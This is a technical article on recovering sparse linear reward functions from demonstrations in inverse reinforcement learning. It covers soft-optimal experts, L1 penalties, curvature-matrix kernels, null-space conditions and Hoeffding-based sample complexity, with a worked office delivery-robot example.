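# Recovering Sparse Linear Reward Functions from Demonstrations: Sample Complexity and Exact Recovery Guarantees

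## What does it mean to recover a sparse reward exactly?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse problem matters when a task is easier to do than to score. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples.

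The sparse version of the problem assumes that only a few of the many features that might matter to the person actually do. If so, a good estimator could return a short list of those features, each with a plus or minus sign. Exact recovery means getting that list right, with nothing missing and nothing extra. This is stricter than requiring the reward to explain the behaviour, because a reward can do that perfectly and still rest on the wrong features.

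### A robot with a hidden reward

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. For a delivery robot in an office, the state is where it stands and what it carries, and the actions are to move, pick up and hand over. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return.

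A linear reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions:

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+\theta_p\phi_p(s,a).$$

*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) credits Abbeel and Ng (2004) with first modelling rewards this way, using features that are either 0 or 1. For the robot, let the first feature be 1 when it delivers a coffee, the second when it delivers mail, and the third when it enters the main corridor. Several hundred more features record details such as the colour of the floor tile, whether the printer is on, and which lift the robot took, making p features in total. The person who steers the robot cares only about coffee (weight 2) and mail (weight 1), so the number of nonzero weights, k, is 2, and the support S is {coffee, mail}. The person steers the robot through n shifts, each recorded as one demonstration.

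With a linear reward, a trajectory's return depends only on its feature counts, meaning how much of each feature it accumulates. Seven coffees and two letters give a return of 16 whatever the route. So, as Gleave and Toyer explain, a policy with the same expected counts as the person's earns the same expected return under the true weights, even if those weights are unknown. The weights are harder to determine, because many choices of θ lead to the same counts.

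### Optimal and soft-optimal experts

Inferring reward weights from behaviour requires an assumption about how the weights produce behaviour. One simple assumption is that the expert is optimal, meaning that they follow a policy with the highest expected return. But if the expert makes a few mistakes, there may be no reward, except a trivial one, that makes the demonstrations optimal.

A soft-optimal expert chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. In symbols, leaving out any discounting of later rewards,

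$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

where Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the expected V of the next state. Working backwards from the last step of the shift gives Q and V everywhere. The resulting policy maximises expected return plus an entropy bonus, a reward for randomising between actions. Slips now have positive probability, and costly slips are rarer than cheap ones.

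A robot with a single decision shows how optimal and soft-optimal experts differ. Each time, it fetches coffee, fetches mail or stays at its dock, and either errand takes it through the corridor once. The three choices are worth 2, 1 and 0 under the true weights. An optimal expert always fetches coffee. A soft-optimal expert fetches coffee 66.5% of the time, fetches mail 24.5% and stays put 9%. Doubling all the weights doesn't change what the optimal expert does, but the soft-optimal expert then fetches coffee about 87% of the time. The frequency of mistakes is therefore evidence about the size of the weights, at least if people really do make mistakes in this way.

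### The penalised loss

For a soft-optimal expert there is a convenient loss to minimise:

$$\underbrace{\max_\pi\big\{\theta\cdot\phi(\pi)+\text{entropy}(\pi)\big\}}_{\text{best achievable under }\theta}\;-\;\theta\cdot\hat\phi\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j=1}^p|\theta_j|.$$

Here φ(π) is the expected feature counts of a policy π, and $\hat\phi$ is the average feature counts in the demonstrations. The first two terms measure how far the demonstrations fall short of the best entropy-regularised return under θ. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses this smooth part without the L1 penalty. It shows that this part is convex, and that minimising it is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation when the dynamics are deterministic.

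Its gradient has a simple form. Raising the weight on coffee slightly raises the best achievable return by the number of coffees that the soft-optimal policy already delivers. The accompanying change in the policy has no first-order effect, because the policy was at its maximum. The gradient is therefore the model's expected feature counts minus the demonstrated ones. Suppose that the record of the one-decision robot is long enough for the averages to match the true probabilities, and start from θ = 0, where the model picks among the three choices at random. Per trip:

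| | Coffee | Mail | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's expected count | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Demonstrated count | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.910 |
| Gradient | −0.332 | +0.089 | −0.243 |

The L1 penalty sets some weights to exactly zero because its slope does not shrink near zero. Moving a weight away from zero raises the penalty by λ per unit and lowers the smooth loss by at most the size of the gradient per unit, so the weight stays at zero unless the size of that gradient exceeds λ. With λ = 0.4, all three weights stay at zero. With λ = 0.3, only the coffee weight becomes nonzero, at about 0.14. An L2 penalty, which adds the squares of the weights instead, is flat at zero, so any nonzero gradient there moves the weight.

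*The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) gives the L1 and L2 solutions for linear regression with uncorrelated features. In the simplest scaling, the L1 solution subtracts λ from the size of the raw estimate, stopping at zero, while the L2 solution divides the raw estimate by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.5, a raw estimate of 0.3 becomes 0 under L1 and 0.2 under L2. With finite data, the counts of hundreds of irrelevant features will almost never match the model's exactly, so an L2 penalty would leave the robot with hundreds of small weights.

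The same mechanism makes the selection depend on units. Suppose the corridor is 20 metres long and someone records metres travelled in it instead of visits. The behaviour is the same, but the corridor's gradient changes from −0.243 to −4.87. As λ decreases from a large value, the corridor now gets a nonzero weight before coffee does, because the weight needed for a given effect is twenty times smaller, and so is the penalty on it.

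Feature scaling can also change which coefficients are zero in regression. Larsson and Wallin fitted L1-penalised regressions to four real datasets, once after standardising the features (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. On one dataset, triazines, the five largest coefficients under standardisation were all exactly zero under the other scaling. Rare binary features are affected most. A feature that equals 1 in one record out of a hundred has about a twenty-fifth of the variance of a feature that equals 1 half the time. In their uncorrelated, noise-free case, the rarer feature therefore needs a weight about 25 times larger to stay nonzero at the same λ without rescaling, and about five times larger after standardisation. Dividing by the variance removes this bias but makes the estimates noisier.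 Freijeiro-González, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga (2025), in *Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures*, add that standardising can disrupt the dependence between features and so give wrong results.

None of this is about rewards, but a reward feature such as "fire door left open" is rare in the same way, and there is no obvious reason it would be an exception. Exact recovery is always relative to a particular scaling of the features.

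### Four kinds of success

Papers on learning rewards use the word "recover" in at least four senses. The weakest is optimality, which requires only that the expert's policy be an optimal policy under the learned reward. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) use this criterion in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They note that a reward of zero everywhere always meets it, since every policy is then optimal, and they exclude that solution by requiring the expert's action to be strictly better than the alternatives.

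Imitation means that the policy computed from the learned reward behaves like the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference in behavior by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between probability distributions, here applied to whole trajectories. Closeness means that the estimated weights lie near the true ones. Exact recovery requires the estimated weights to have the right support and signs. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, defines it for regression using a sign function that equals +1, −1 or 0. An estimate is successful if its signs match the true ones on every coordinate, including the zeros.

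The one-decision robot separates all four. The true weights on coffee, mail and corridor are (2, 1, 0).

| Estimated weights | Is always fetching coffee optimal? | Soft-optimal choices: coffee / mail / dock | Distance from the true weights | Support and signs right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | yes | 66.5% / 24.5% / 9.0% | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 1) | yes | 66.5% / 24.5% / 9.0% | 1.73 | no |
| (1, 0, 0) | yes | 57.6% / 21.2% / 21.2% | 1.41 | no |
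| (2, 1, 0.05) | yes | 66.8% / 24.6% / 8.6% | 0.05 | no |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0) | yes | 42.6% / 31.6% / 25.8% | 1.70 | yes |
| (0, 0, 0) | yes, tied | 33.3% each | 2.24 | no |

Every row passes the optimality test, which suggests the test is weak. The weights (1, 0, 1) also pass the imitation test perfectly, because coffee is still worth 2 in total (1 plus 1 for the corridor) and mail is still worth 1 (0 plus 1 for the corridor). But the corridor has replaced mail in the support. More demonstrations of the same trips cannot help, and the L1 penalty does harm here because it is smaller for the wrong vector, whose absolute weights sum to 2, than for the true one, whose absolute weights sum to 3.

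The error would show up in a building where the robot can cross the corridor empty-handed. An empty crossing there earns as much as a mail delivery under (1, 0, 1), but nothing under the true weights.

Exact recovery in this sense means identifying which features matter and in which direction, but not how much they matter. An estimate can therefore be close to the true weights without achieving exact recovery, or the reverse. The weights (2, 1, 0.05) are nearly perfect, but they include a feature that does not belong. The weights (0.5, 0.2, 0) identify the right features with the right signs but predict behaviour badly. An estimator could achieve both closeness and exact recovery, for instance by refitting the weights on the selected features.

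Closeness also depends on how error is measured. The table uses Euclidean distance. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) learns a sparse linear reward from pairwise choices and measures the error in predicted reward differences on the pairs in the data. If those pairs are drawn from the robot's three options, (1, 0, 1) has zero error on that measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight the error by the curvature matrix H, the second derivative of the expected loss at the true weights, which also gives zero error for the swap between mail and corridor. For their main theorem, they assume that no such undetected changes exist. A small error on either measure suggests good predictions in the same environment, but it does not determine the support unless some further condition holds.

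### What counts as one sample

Sample complexity is how much data is enough to succeed with a given probability, say 95%, as a function of p, k and whatever else makes the problem hard. This definition leaves open what counts as success and what the unit of data is.

Wainwright counts each noisy linear measurement of the weights as one sample. For independent Gaussian features, he proves that the L1 method switches from failure to success at around 2k log(p − k) + k + 1 measurements as the problem grows, where k is the number of relevant features and p is the total. With five relevant features, the formula gives about 75 measurements when there are 1,000 features in total and about 98 when there are 10,000. His analysis involves neither an expert nor planning.

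Yao and colleagues count comparisons, each of which gives at most one bit of information about which of two options a person preferred. In their setting, the best achievable squared error in predicted reward differences with n comparisons scales as k log(p/k)/n, compared with p/n without sparsity.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count an entire expert trajectory as one sample. A shift of ten trips is therefore one sample, even though it contains ten choices. A longer shift may be more informative, but it doesn't increase the sample count n.

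Komanduru and Honorio take the expert's policy as given and count the samples needed to estimate the transition probabilities, so the expert's choices are not a source of uncertainty. They minimise an L1 norm to favour sparse rewards, much as Ng and Russell's linear programme did in 2000 with an L1 penalty. They prove that the expert's policy is optimal under the recovered reward, but not that the reward has the correct support.

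Here n is the number of demonstrations, so for the robot it is the number of recorded shifts needed before the estimate includes coffee and mail, both with positive weights, and none of the other several hundred features. A bound on the number of measurements, comparisons or transitions does not by itself give the number of shifts.

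## When do demonstrations determine a sparse reward at all?

Rewards that use different features can lead to the same behaviour, as with the weights (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). To separate this problem from sampling error, suppose the analyst has unlimited demonstrations and knows the expert's policy exactly. More data of the same kind can't remove any doubt that remains about the reward.

### Optimal experts and the cone of compatible rewards

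Take an expert who is optimal and always chooses the same action in a given state. The analyst then learns only that no other action would have been better. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the expert's policy π afterwards, with no entropy bonus. The policy is optimal when

$$Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))\;\ge\;Q^\pi(s,a)\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

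With the policy fixed, $Q^\pi$ is a weighted sum of the rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality in the reward and, for a linear reward, in the reward's weights. If two rewards satisfy all the inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The compatible rewards therefore form a convex cone, which always contains the reward that is zero everywhere.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) describes the whole cone of compatible rewards for an expert who only has to be optimal from the given starting states. A reward is compatible exactly when it equals a term that changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, minus a nonnegative penalty on state–action pairs the expert never uses.

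For the one-decision robot, an expert who always fetches coffee gives two inequalities. The coffee weight must be at least the mail weight, and the coffee and corridor weights must add up to at least zero. The true weights (2, 1, 0) on coffee, mail and corridor satisfy both, but so do (2, −5, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The demonstrations therefore don't determine even the sign of the mail weight, and observing more shifts would only repeat the same two inequalities.

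The true weights also satisfy both inequalities strictly, so coffee remains the best choice after any small enough change to the weights, including putting a small weight on a feature that doesn't matter. The zeros in the estimate must then come entirely from the analyst's preference for sparse rewards, which can also remove a feature that does matter. Suppose the analyst rules out the zero reward by requiring coffee to beat each alternative by at least 1. The compatible weights with the smallest L1 norm are then (1, 0, 0), which leave out mail. This omission is hard to blame on the estimator, because the expert never had a reason to fetch mail.

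A demonstration adds a new inequality only when the expert makes a new choice. If the coffee machine breaks and the expert sends the robot for mail instead of leaving it at the dock, the mail and corridor weights must add up to at least zero, but this doesn't determine the mail weight itself.

### Soft-optimal experts and potential shaping

A soft-optimal expert gives equations instead of inequalities. Writing out Q in log π(a | s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and rearranging gives

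$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\mathbb E\big[V(s')\big].$$

The analyst knows log π but not V, and can define a reward by replacing V with any function ψ of the state and the time step that equals zero once the shift is over. The expert's policy is soft-optimal for every reward defined this way. At the last step, Q is log π + ψ. The soft value is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the actions, which equals ψ because the probabilities sum to 1. The same calculation then works at each earlier step, back to the start.

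Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, write these equations as one linear system in which the rewards and the values are both unknown. With 50 states, 4 actions, 10 time steps and a reward that may change at every step, there are 2,000 rewards. The free function leaves 500 degrees of freedom, so the policy fixes only 1,500 independent combinations of the rewards.

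Any two compatible rewards differ by a term ψ(s) − E[ψ(s′)], known as potential shaping. Over a trajectory, these terms cancel in expectation, leaving only the value of ψ at the starting state, which no action can change. For the robot, one such term adds 1 when it picks up a coffee, subtracts 1 when it hands the coffee over, and subtracts 1 if it is still holding the coffee at the end of the shift. If the robot starts empty-handed, these always sum to zero.

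In their 2026 paper on fast rates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the starting distribution and transitions are fixed, two rewards produce the same soft-optimal trajectories only if they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes in places that no policy can reach. This extends a result of Cao and colleagues (2021) from finite problems to general state and action spaces.

Their 2023 paper explains how much this depends on the entropy bonus. One example has a single state with two actions, worth 0 and 2. A soft-optimal expert chooses them 12% and 88% of the time, and these probabilities determine the difference between the rewards. If a penalty on squared probabilities replaces the entropy bonus, the expert never chooses the worse action. Lowering that action's reward further doesn't change the expert's behavior, so the demonstrations are again consistent with a whole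 cone of rewards.

Hidden constraints cause a similar problem. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's companion example, a rule caps the probability of choosing the better action at 75%. The expert chooses it 75% of the time, and would do the same if its reward were 20 instead of 2. An analyst who doesn't know about the cap would infer a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.1, instead of the true 2.

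### The curvature matrix and its kernel

Linear features remove much of this freedom. The weight vectors θ and θ + v lead to the same soft-optimal behaviour only if the reward with weights v is a shaping term. A few hundred features can usually represent only a few of the possible shaping terms, and sometimes none.

The curvature matrix H identifies the ones they can. Let $A_j(s,a)$ be the advantage of an action for feature j. This is the expected remaining total of the feature after taking action a in state s, minus the expected remaining total just before the choice. Both expectations assume that the soft-optimal policy continues to the end. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper, the entries of H are

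$$H_{jl}=\sum_t \mathbb E\big[A_j(s_t,a_t)\,A_l(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

divided by the weight on the entropy bonus, which is 1 here. For a direction v, this makes $v^\top H v$ the sum over time steps of the expected squared advantage of the combined feature $v\cdot\phi$. It is zero exactly when no available action ever changes the expected total of that combination. These directions form the kernel of H, and the compatible weight vectors are the true weights plus anything in the kernel.

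If the transitions are deterministic and every shift starts in the same state, H is the covariance matrix of the feature totals. With random transitions, the same paper splits the covariance into a part due to the expert's choices, which is H, and a part due to chance. The full covariance can be much larger than H. Suppose the robot can either try a coffee machine that works half the time or stay put. If the machine works, the robot always hands over the coffee at the next step, for a reward of 2. The soft-optimal expert tries the machine 73% of the time. The number of coffees then has a variance of 0.232, but H is only 0.049, so using the variance as the curvature would overstate it almost fivefold.

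In the extreme case, a feature varies from shift to shift, but the demonstrations provide no information about its weight. The printer may turn on or off every hour, but if no action affects it, its row of H is zero. The L1 penalty will then set the printer's weight to zero, even if the person cares about it.

The kernel can also contain combinations of features that do matter, in two ways. In the one-decision robot example, the corridor count equals the coffee count plus the mail count for every available action, so moving weight from the two errands to the corridor leaves the reward unchanged. When the features are pick-ups, hand-overs and undelivered coffees, moving weight between them changes the reward by a shaping term.

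Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper gives a rank test for shaping terms. The test uses two tables, one listing the features of every state–action pair and the other listing the possible shaping terms. If their ranks add up to the rank of the two tables placed side by side, then no nonzero reward built from the features is a shaping term, and the true reward is the only compatible one. But passing the test doesn't guarantee unique weights. The example of the robot with the corridor feature could pass even if several weight vectors give the same reward.

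The kernel is the same for every θ, because each soft-optimal policy gives every available action a positive probability, so all of these policies can reach the same states. An analyst who knows the environment can therefore find the kernel before collecting any demonstrations, for example by computing H at θ = 0, where the reward is zero everywhere.

### When sparsity picks the true weights

Suppose that the true weights on coffee, mail and corridor are (1, 1, 0). Either errand is worth 1 and staying at the dock is worth 0. The alternative (0, 0, 1) gives the same three values, because both errands pass through the corridor. Under either weight vector the expert fetches coffee 42.2% of the time, fetches mail 42.2% and stays put 15.5%. The curvature matrix is

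$$H\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.244&-0.178&0.066\\-0.178&0.244&0.066\\0.066&0.066&0.131\end{pmatrix}.$$

Up to rounding, the third column is the sum of the other two, so the kernel consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1). The true vector has L1 norm 2, while the alternative, (0, 0, 1), has L1 norm 1. With unlimited data, the penalised estimate approaches the compatible vector with the smallest L1 norm as λ shrinks towards zero, so it converges to the alternative, which rewards the robot for corridors.

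Counting features instead of adding up absolute weights gives the same wrong answer, since the corridor explains in one feature what really takes two. But the outcome depends on the true weights as well as the kernel:

| True weights | Fewest nonzero weights | Smallest L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, −1, 0) | three-way tie: (1, −1, 0), (2, 0, −1), (0, −2, 1) | (1, −1, 0) |
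| (2, 1, 0) | three-way tie: (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, −1, 2) | (1, 0, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

A true θ with at most k nonzero weights is the unique sparsest compatible vector if the kernel contains no nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries. This is because two vectors with at most k nonzero weights each differ by a vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. The condition is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every such θ. If the kernel does contain such a vector, its nonzero entries can be split between two weight vectors, with the signs reversed in one of them, so that each has at most k nonzero weights. These two weight vectors produce the same behaviour.

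The block of H for every set of 2k features must be invertible. A theorem for ranking data uses the same idea, called Kruskal rank. For the robot, the smallest dependent set has three features, so the guarantee covers only k = 1.

For the L1 norm, what matters is the size of the entries of a kernel vector as well as their number. Let S be the true support. Moving from the true weights by v lowers the penalty on S by at most the sum of |v_j| over S. It raises the penalty outside S by the sum of |v_j| over the remaining features. The true weights are therefore the unique L1-smallest choice if

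$$\sum_{j\in S}|v_j|\;<\;\sum_{j\notin S}|v_j|\qquad\text{for every nonzero } v \text{ in the kernel.}$$

This is the null-space condition, which covers every combination of signs and sizes on S. For one particular θ, the exact requirement replaces the left-hand side by $\big|\sum_{j\in S}\operatorname{sign}(\theta_j)\,v_j\big|$. For the kernel vector (1, 1, −1) and the weights (1, −1, 0), this gives 0 < 1, so L1 succeeds. For the weights (1, 1, 0), it would require 2 < 1, so L1 fails. The failure occurs when two relevant features have weights of the same sign and another feature is their sum, because that feature can replace both at once.

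Requiring the null-space condition for every support of size k is stricter than requiring a unique sparsest vector. The condition fails if some kernel vector has only 2k nonzero entries, because S could contain the k largest of them. Changing units can change the L1 estimate, but it never affects which compatible vector has the fewest nonzero weights. Suppose the log records coffee in trays of four cups, so that each trip adds a quarter of a tray, and the person values each cup at 1 and everything else at 0. The true weights are now (4, 0, 0), and no other compatible vector has only one nonzero weight. But (0, −1, 1) also gives a coffee trip a value of 1 and a mail trip a value of 0, and its L1 norm is 2 instead of 4, so the L1 estimate is that the person likes the corridor and dislikes mail.

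These conditions are hard to check when there are many features. Checking the exact requirement for one candidate support with given signs means solving a linear programme. With 300 features there are 44,850 possible pairs, which is few enough to check, but more than 10^18 possible sets of ten. Proofs for finite data usually assume the incoherence condition, which is stronger than the exact requirement but easier to state.

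Other kinds of simplicity can be easier to optimise. Shehab and colleagues look for the reward that changes least often over time. Their algorithm starts at the last step and extends an interval backwards for as long as some constant reward explains the policy, then starts a new interval. They prove that this runs in polynomial time and gives the fewest possible changes. They also look for a reward built from the fewest features when the features are unknown. This becomes a problem of minimising the rank of a matrix. Both methods find a simple explanation of the behaviour, but the expert's real reward is not guaranteed to be the simplest one that explains it.

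### More environments, discount factors and experts

Observing choices in which a direction matters removes it from the kernel. If the same person gives demonstrations in several environments with the same reward weights, the curvature matrix of the combined loss is a weighted sum of the individual curvature matrices. Each matrix $H$ is positive semidefinite, so the sum of the terms $v^\top H v$ is zero only if every term is zero. The combined kernel is therefore the intersection of the individual kernels.

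One well-chosen environment can be enough. In a second building, the robot can also cross the corridor empty-handed. Under (1, 1, 0), the empty crossing has zero reward, so the expert chooses each errand 36.6% of the time and the empty crossing and the dock 13.4% each. Under (0, 0, 1), the empty crossing has the same reward as an errand, so the expert chooses it and each errand 29.7% of the time and the dock 10.9%. The kernel in this building contains only zero, so the L1 norm is no longer needed to choose between the two explanations. A third building where every errand still uses the corridor would have added nothing, however different its floor plan.

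For rewards without a feature restriction, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove a sharper result. A recovered reward that predicts behaviour under all small changes to the transitions and under any safety constraints must equal the true reward up to a constant. This is because shaping terms depend on the transitions, so a term that cancels in one environment generally doesn't cancel completely in another. The proof finds two environments, arbitrarily close to the original, in which only constant shifts of the true reward keep predicting correctly. Their closeness doesn't matter with unlimited data, but with finite data, two nearly identical environments would produce nearly identical behaviour, and the analyst would need a very long record to tell them apart. The paper relates this theorem to work on learning from several experts by Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues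 (2022).

Discount factors, which set how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, work in the same way. Suppose a robot can either stay put or pick up a coffee, which it then always hands over one step later. The person puts weight 0 on pick-ups and weight 2 on hand-overs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Putting weight 1.8 on pick-ups and 0 on hand-overs gives the same value with a smaller L1 norm. Discounting thus biases L1 towards early signs of success over the success itself, since a reward that arrives sooner needs less weight. If the same person also gives demonstrations with a discount factor of 0.5, the true weights make the trip worth 1.0, while the alternative weights still make it worth 1.8. The two sets of demonstrations together can therefore distinguish the true weights from the alternative, provided that the analyst knows both discount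 factors.

If two experts share the reward, environment, discount factor and entropy weight, they have the same policy, so the second one only adds data. Experts with different reward weights are somewhat more useful if the analyst can assume that they care about the same features. The corridor feature alone could explain the behavior of an expert with weights (1, 1, 0), but not that of an expert with weights (2, 1, 0). Any list of features that explains both must have at least two entries. But all three possible pairs still work, because the kernel doesn't depend on the expert's weights.

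### Averaging instead of choosing

An analyst who can't get more varied demonstrations can average over the compatible rewards instead of picking one, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They compare three ways of choosing a policy for a new environment: take any compatible reward and hope it is the right one, guard against the worst compatible reward, or do well on average. The average is easy to work with because a policy's return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the best average performance is the one that is best for the average reward.

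The compatible set is unbounded, so the average depends on how one bounds it. Lazzati and Metelli show that limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others before any data are observed, so they put symmetric limits on the values and advantages instead. For a soft-optimal expert, every shaping function ψ then comes with its opposite −ψ, and the two cancel in the average, leaving log π(a | s) up to scale. For an optimal expert, the rescaled average in each visited state is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the other actions. In a state that the expert never visits, every action gets a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. Planning with either average in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal under the true reward.

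This avoids choosing a wrong list of features, but it doesn't identify the right one. In the worked example, averaging the two explanations gives weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which are compatible with the behaviour but involve all three features. An empty crossing in the second building is then worth 0.5, halfway between the true value of 0 and the L1 estimate of 1.

Averaging over all possible reward tables gives the log-policy as the reward, which favors the expert's actions regardless of their purpose. Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid where the new environment reversed the arrow actions, so "left" moved the agent right. Their policies tended to repeat the expert's actions, even though those actions now moved the agent the opposite way. An expert who wanted to reach a particular cell would have switched to the opposite arrow, as would a planner with the correct sparse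 reward.

Their method is meant for cases with no extra structure to rely on. Sparsity is extra structure, and whether to use it depends on how much one trusts that assumption. If the true reward is sparse and the null-space condition holds, choosing the vector with the smallest L1 norm recovers the weights exactly, whereas averaging ignores the sparsity. If a feature like the corridor can replace several relevant ones, L1 minimization selects a single wrong vector, and the average is also wrong but has a smaller error.

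## Why can the number of demonstrations grow only with the logarithm of the number of features?

With a finite record, the analyst knows the expert's expected feature counts only approximately. The demonstrations enter the penalised loss in one place, the average feature counts $\hat\phi$. Any harm from having too few of them therefore comes through the error

$$\Delta=\hat\phi-\phi(\pi_E),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. If the expert is soft-optimal with true weights θ*, the model's policy at θ* is the expert's policy. The gradient of the smooth loss there, expected counts minus demonstrated counts, is then exactly −Δ. With unlimited data it would be zero and θ* would minimise the smooth loss. With n demonstrations, each of the p features has its own sampling error.

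### The largest of p errors

Suppose the shifts are independent and each feature's total over a shift lies between −B and B. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded independent quantities strays from its mean, gives for any one feature

$$P\big(|\Delta_j|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2B^2}\Big).$$

The chance that at least one of the p errors exceeds ε is at most the sum of the p separate chances. This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

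$$\max_j|\Delta_j|\;\le\; B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2p/\delta)}{n}}.$$

A tolerance of ε therefore requires $2B^2\log(2p/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ shifts. The second column below uses this formula with B = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The third column uses Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only a bound on the variance (here 1).

| Number of features | Shifts needed, by Hoeffding | Shifts needed, by Chebyshev |
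|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,950 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | about 8,480 | 8 million |
| 1,000,000 | about 14,000 | 8 billion |

The logarithm comes from the exponential in Hoeffding's inequality. In this example, about 1,840 more shifts cut the bound on each feature's chance of failure tenfold, so the same overall bound holds for ten times as many features. Chebyshev's bound falls only in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many features need ten times as many shifts. The required number of shifts could therefore grow faster than logarithmically if feature totals occasionally take enormous values. Under either bound, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of shifts.

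The union bound doesn't require the features to be independent. It still holds if the corridor count equals the coffee count plus the mail count, though it is loose when many features nearly duplicate each other. A related argument covers some infinite collections of features. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) considers yes-or-no features such as "the temperature is above x", for every possible x. It replaces log p with a term based on the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that the features can split in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 samples, the formula keeps every error below about 0.096 with 95% probability.

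### How the L1 penalty uses this bound

Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimate and $\hat\pi$ its soft-optimal policy. As before, a weight stays at zero only if its gradient is at most λ in size. Where a weight is nonzero, the slope of the penalty must cancel the gradient exactly. So

$$\hat\phi_j-\phi_j(\hat\pi)=\lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat\theta_j)\ \text{ if }\hat\theta_j\neq0,\qquad \big|\hat\phi_j-\phi_j(\hat\pi)\big|\le\lambda\ \text{ if }\hat\theta_j=0.$$

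The learned policy matches every demonstrated feature count to within λ, and it misses by exactly λ on the features with nonzero weight. In the one-decision example with λ = 0.3 and unlimited data, the coffee weight is about 0.14 and the other weights are zero. The policy fetches coffee 36.5% of the time, exactly 30 points below the expert's 66.5%. Its mail count is off by 7 points and its corridor count by 23, both within the 30-point limit.

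Finding the policy with the highest entropy among all policies whose feature counts are within λ of the demonstrated ones gives the same estimate. Dudík and colleagues use this equivalence for probability distributions and credit it to Kazama and Tsujii (2003). For policies, the equivalence comes from swapping the minimum over rewards with the maximum over policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) explain that after this swap, inverse reinforcement learning matches the expert's state–action frequencies, and the allowed class of rewards determines how distance is measured. Limiting the L1 norm of the weights makes the distance the largest error in any feature count, while limiting the Euclidean norm makes it the Euclidean length of the whole error vector.

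As features are added, the largest error grows much more slowly than the Euclidean length of the error vector. Suppose each of a million feature totals is +1 or −1 with equal probability. After 14,000 shifts, the largest error is probably below 0.05, but the Euclidean length is about 8.5, because a million small errors add up. With the L1 penalty, only the largest error has to be small.

### From matched counts to similar behaviour

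A short argument turns this into a guarantee about behaviour. Let L be the smooth loss with the expert's true expected counts in place of the averages. The smooth loss computed from the data is then $L(\theta)-\theta\cdot\Delta$. Since the estimate minimises the penalised loss, it does at least as well as the true weights:

$$L(\hat\theta)-\hat\theta\cdot\Delta+\lambda\|\hat\theta\|_1\;\le\;L(\theta^*)-\theta^*\!\cdot\Delta+\lambda\|\theta^*\|_1 .$$

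Now suppose that λ is at least the largest error in Δ. For any vector v, $v\cdot\Delta$ is at most $\|v\|_1$ times that largest error, so $(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot\Delta$ is at most $\lambda\|\hat\theta\|_1+\lambda\|\theta^*\|_1$. After rearranging, the terms in $\|\hat\theta\|_1$ cancel, leaving

$$L(\hat\theta)-L(\theta^*)\;\le\;2\lambda\|\theta^*\|_1 .$$

For a soft-optimal expert, the excess loss on the left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's. This follows from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper, which proves that a policy's shortfall from the best entropy-regularised return equals the divergence from its trajectories to those of the soft-optimal policy, multiplied by the weight on the entropy bonus, which is 1 here. The result also holds with random transitions, because both policies face the same ones.

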